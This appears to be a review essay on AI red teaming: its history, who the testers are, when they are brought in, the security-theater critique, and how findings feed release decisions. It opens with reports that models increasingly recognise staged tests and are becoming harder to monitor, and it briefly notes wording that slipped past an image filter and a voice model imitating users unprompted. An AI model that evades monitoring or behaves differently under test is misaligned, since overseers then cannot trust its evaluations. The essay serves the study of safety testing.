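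Testers often learn that a model suspects something by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but they may not be able to rely on this for much longer. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report based on 25 interviews with experts, warned that AI systems were likely to become harder to audit and monitor. By December, AISI was reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent were weakening in the models it tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that article, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

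Companies can respond by relying less on staged tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial auditing as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring models during training and use. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of models recognising staged tests. It needs people who can read many ordinary records and notice what is odd, which is closer to a defender's work than an attacker's. But most records of real use don't exist until a model is released, so whoever decides whether to release it still has to rely heavily on tests the model may recognise.

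## How attackers came to work on safety in AI companies

AI companies hired attackers years before researchers had much evidence about how well an attacker's judgment carries over to AI. The first recruits mostly did ordinary security work. As the products changed, the job changed too, and companies began asking chemists, doctors and members of the public to do it, still using the term "red teaming".

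### From war games to Microsoft's AI red team

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American simulations in the Cold War used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency formed red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems, and in the 1990s other organisations hired similar groups, at first known as tiger teams.

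Military red teams often had a broader task than breaking in. After intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind their own side's plans. Such a team could conclude that a plan was a bad idea, whereas a team that tests a computer network normally assumes that the network should exist.

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, building on its existing red teams. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work changed. At first the team looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled the machine-learning models of the time. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Microsoft built language models into its own products, the team focused more on harmful content. By October 2024 it had tested more than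 100 products in more than 80 operations.

Some of those operations needed a hacker's skills. In one, the team found that an AI service for processing videos relied on an outdated component with a well-known type of flaw. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video file and perhaps reached internal systems. The flaw had nothing to do with the AI model, and the developers dealt with it by updating the component and isolating it from the network.

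Other operations had little to do with hacking. The team tested an image generator for gender bias by writing descriptions of people that left out their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. They ran each description 50 times and labelled the men and women in the pictures by hand. In another operation, testers played users who had lost someone close to them or talked about harming themselves, and watched how a chatbot replied. The team was writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

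Bullwinkel and colleagues think only subject experts can accurately judge a model's answers on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. In several operations, they asked such experts about content the team could not assess. They consider the severity of ordinary security flaws straightforward to assess, but it might not be, since many professionals in Wunder's study of severity scores changed their own ratings within nine months.

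### Outside experts and government testers

OpenAI relied more on people from outside the company. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) dates this practice to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In 2023, OpenAI publicly invited "domain experts" from various fields to join a Red Teaming Network.

OpenAI chose different experts for different products. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and bias. Scientists helped assess how well the o1 models, released in 2024, could write protocols for biology experiments. Ahmad and colleagues give two reasons for using outsiders, neither related to skill at attacking. Outsiders know things that OpenAI's staff don't, and their involvement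 reduces conflicts of interest, or the appearance of them.

Other developers were trying different kinds of testers at about the same time. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, dates DeepMind's use of one language model to attack another to February 2022, and Anthropic's report on its crowdworkers to that August. Google also had an AI red team, and a 2023 company article called its members "the ethical hackers making AI safer".

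In 2023, Anthropic used the phrase "frontier threats red teaming" for tests of whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. That year the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran an exercise on biological attacks. Participants played malicious actors planning one, some with a language model and some without, and the researchers compared their plans. This is much closer to rating risk than a jailbreak is, because it measures what the model adds to the information already on the internet.

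Governments also got involved in testing. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* lists the American and British AI safety institutes among the organisations the company works with to test new models. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

### Who the testers are

Individual careers are a poor guide to how often hackers move into AI safety. The best-known example is Carlini, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic after years of attacking machine-learning models. Anthropic could judge him on work very similar to the work it wanted done, so his move is weak evidence about whether a company should trust someone who has only attacked ordinary software.

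The red teamers in interview studies are often young, new to the work and trained in something other than security. These studies aren't censuses of the profession, so they can't show how many testers used to be hackers.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with those who did. Most were at technology companies or universities. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. One participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior testers faced a defending team of 17 senior engineers. The researchers recruited through social networks and referrals, so the participants may not be typical even within China.

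*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people in eight countries who build or reuse collections of test prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. The sample leans towards universities because only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part. The researchers also left out projects about security exploits, which must have excluded some former hackers. But they started with the people who made the most downloaded and cited collections, so the interviews are a reasonable guide to how people build widely used tests.

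Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts. They mostly judged their work by attack success rate and by how much of the range of possible prompts it covered. They paid less attention to deciding what counted as harm. Ten had reused existing prompt collections and usually kept the definitions of harm that came with them. One concentrated on requests for illegal advice because these seemed the most important and straightforward. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a popular collection because he disagreed with their labels. A third, working abroad, wasn't sure whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different at home.

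None of the 22 people had worked with an expert from outside computer science on a red-teaming project, though one said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Another said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem". People skilled at finding failures were therefore also rating the risk, often because nobody else was available to do it.

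Practitioners disagree about who should test AI systems. Singh's report, a joint project of the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. One interviewee, an AI governance specialist, was annoyed by a perceived lack of respect for expertise in testing. The specialist said companies were using "literally people you pick off the street" and asked why anyone should believe their results. A doctor who also works on machine learning complained instead that she had read many bad papers in which nobody seemed to have consulted a doctor, and that in some of them the task itself made no medical sense.

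Singh and colleagues conclude that red teaming requires knowledge of AI, of the field where people will use it, and of what particular groups find harmful. They also warn that testers need some familiarity with a system to know where to begin, but that too much leads them to look for failures they have seen before.

One of the people Ren et al. interviewed had noticed that red-teaming colleagues who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for flaws along the same lines as the developers, and so tried attacks the developers had already defended against. In the Build It, Break It contests, however, teams that had built a working program found more flaws than teams that hadn't. But they were attacking other people's programs, not programs built by colleagues whose assumptions they might have picked up.

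### When the red team arrives

A skilled attacker may achieve little if the company brings them in too late. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and perhaps a delay.

In one project, testers attacked an AI system for weather prediction. They fed it invented disasters and paused the sensors connected to it. At first the company's leaders were amused and thought the fake disasters might make good publicity. Once they understood that the weakness was in the system's basic design and that the defenders could not fix it, they ordered the testers to stop. "They want the blue team to win," one tester said, meaning the defenders. A tester at another company recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted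 that letting the defenders win would avoid a lot of trouble.

Elsewhere, the testers' task was so narrow that their experience hardly mattered. An expert on risk management, invited to test a government chatbot, received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. An engineer at an online retailer explained that the company only wanted to avoid being the least compliant in its industry, so that the regulator would go after another company instead. Hackers complain about this kind of checklist, where testers look for nothing beyond what the regulator demands.

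These stories come from a few people, and their employers might tell them differently. But anyone who tests a product a week before its launch, in China or elsewhere, faces incentives similar to the ones these people describe.

Even so, most of the practitioners in Singh's report preferred to red-team late. One pointed out that nobody knows exactly what the application is or how people will use it until then. Another said her team did it only for major releases, because a full exercise for every small change would cost too much and slow everything down. Testing before release matters most when a company plans to let anyone download its model, since it can't take the model back. An expert on auditing algorithms thought testing before release couldn't be enough, because testers don't use a product as customers do. The expert also wanted companies to study how released models affect real people.

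Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models and lost its original purpose of questioning a whole plan. They would start red teaming much earlier, at a system's inception, and they propose questions for each of seven stages from then until retirement. At inception, for example, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how an opponent might misuse the result. During maintenance, it would ask whether anyone would notice the model slowly getting worse.

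The weather project supports this argument, because a few hours of threat modeling at the design stage might have exposed the weakness while it was still easy to fix. The narrowing isn't universal. Microsoft's team tests whole products, and it found the video flaw by looking beyond the model. Nobody has measured whether this broader approach prevents more harm. Singh's report also argues for it, but the support is only partly independent, since two of the three people who wrote *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* belong to the alliance that co-produced the report. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their assumption that cybersecurity practices will transfer to AI "may not hold", because AI models behave less predictably and their effects depend so much on the people around them.

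There is a case for both reviewing a product's design and testing the finished product. Testers can find many failures only once the product is finished, but objections to the design are more useful before the company has spent its budget. The people who raise those objections don't need to be good at jailbreaks.

### The charge of security theater

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) applied the term to claims about AI red teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, two years before Feffer's experiment on red-teaming instructions. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but argue that offering something so loosely defined as the answer to every concern about a model's safety verges on security theater.

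One paper examined six publicly described red-teaming exercises, including the tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. All six found problems, including harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model. For three of them, the organisers published no specific examples of the problems. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems properly.

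Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers and found the term used for very different activities. Of these papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 concentrated on risks that nearly everybody would recognise as harmful, such as leaking private information.

No exercise in the public reports stopped a release, but this is only limited evidence that the exercises are ineffective. A company that cancels a model has little reason to publish an account of its testing, so a search of public reports would probably miss such cases. A finding can also be valuable without stopping a release. For example, when outside testers found that some innocent-looking wording got past DALL-E 2's ban on sexual images, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before deploying the system.

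The critics' better argument is that skill at attacking systems doesn't make people willing to recommend blocking a release or give them the power to block it. An internal red team may never recommend it, because its members work for the company that wants to sell the product. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it but often have no power to make it happen.

Companies have conceded much of this. Ahmad and colleagues cite the critique when they write that red teaming "is not a panacea", and thank Feffer among their advisers. They also warn that findings become outdated as a company updates its model, and that testers will need more and more specialised knowledge to judge the risk of what models produce. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) repeats both warnings.

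Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge a "healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and answer it mostly with examples of what their team has found. They don't think anyone can guarantee that an AI system is safe. They aim to test and repair a system repeatedly so that attacking it costs more than the attacker would gain, a goal borrowed from ordinary security. This makes sense for fraud, but it doesn't help decide how often a chatbot may give bad advice to a user in distress, because there is no attacker to deter.

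The companies agree that red teaming can't prove safety, and they have shown that it finds real problems. They have said much less about what a red team would have to find for them to hold a model back. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to settle this beforehand. They propose a list of questions, including what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for repairs, but whoever uses the list still has to decide the answers.

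### From a finding to a release

OpenAI's white paper describes in some detail what happens to a finding. The process has roughly four steps:

1. Staff decide what to test, using threat modeling, early test results and their knowledge of earlier problems. Outside experts can then add to the list or narrow it.
2. A red teamer records the prompt and the model's reply, gives the risk a rating, such as low, medium or high, and may explain how they chose it.
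3. Staff check whether a written policy covers the reply and, if so, whether the reply breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave.
4. Staff use the finding to improve safeguards and, where they can, to build an automatic test for later models.

Red teamers found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could hold spoken conversations, sometimes began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. The seriousness of this was open to debate, since a criminal might use an imitated voice for fraud, but a model that does it by accident is mostly unsettling. OpenAI could partly avoid that debate because it had a simple standard that the assistant should keep to its preset voices. Any other voice counted as a failure, whether or not it did harm. The company then developed safeguards and tests to detect when the model departed from its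 assigned voice.

In this case, a written rule determined whether the behaviour was a failure, and software took over detecting it. But people had to notice the behaviour first, and no list of known problems would have led them to look for it. A test can measure what share of failures a safeguard catches, but people also had to decide how high that share needed to be before the product could go on sale.

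The same thing happened with DALL-E 3 on a larger scale. Testers who were free to explore found gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like some of theirs, and used another program to check whether the system refused or rewrote each one properly. Software could then check every later version for problems that experienced testers had found.

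Ahmad and colleagues say much more about these steps than about how anyone decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. They write that red teaming should go together with "externally specified thresholds", meaning limits set by someone other than the developer. Until such limits exist, a company can change the thresholds it sets for itself. And a threshold on a test score helps only with dangers that someone has already built a test for.

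Microsoft explicitly separates the red team, which identifies risks, from the product teams, which work out what to do about them. Both companies' papers describe red teams mainly as a source of findings for other people to act on. If that is typical, attackers' skill at judging safety may matter less in practice than whether decision-makers understand what the attackers' results prove.

The reports that red teamers fill in may not help them. At OpenAI, the common elements of a report, such as the prompt, the type of problem and the level of risk, all describe a failure that the tester found. Someone deciding on a release would also want to know what the tester tried without success, how long they spent on it, and how likely they think they were to find a serious flaw if there was one. A company that kept those estimates of likelihood could check them against the flaws that others found later.

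### Skill, prestige and convenience

The simplest explanation for hiring attackers is that they are good at finding failures. The evidence for this is solid where the target resembles ordinary software, as Microsoft's video service did. The red teamer at FAR.AI, who chose far better attacks than a random generator did, shows that practice on language models helps too.

Prestige may also have played a part. Computer security is an older profession with a reputation for rigour, and "red teaming" sounds more serious than "trying to get bad answers from a chatbot". An American executive order on AI in 2023 used the term eight times. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of the experts who replied agreed at least somewhat that leading AI laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. The practice had no consistent definition, so this agreement can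 hardly rest on evidence of how well it works. It may reflect a wish for independent scrutiny rather than deference to hackers.

If companies mainly wanted the prestige of the profession, they could use its terms without hiring anyone from it, and some seem to have done so. The interns and recent graduates in China were called red teamers but often had neither the experience nor the freedom that red teamers have in security. The title alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone skilled has tested a system.

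Companies probably also hired attackers partly because it was convenient. Microsoft already employed red teams when it began to worry about attacks on AI, so it was natural to give them the work. The European Union's AI Act adds to the demand for testers by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose what adversarial testing they have done. These developers need testers soon, and people who attack systems for a living already know how to plan a test and write up the results.

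None of this shows how much a company should rely on the opinions of the attackers it has hired. Others can check their record at examining the servers, tools and permissions around a model. But when they judge how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, they are at best using referred expertise, and RAND's comparison of plans made with and without a model is a better guide than their years of experience.
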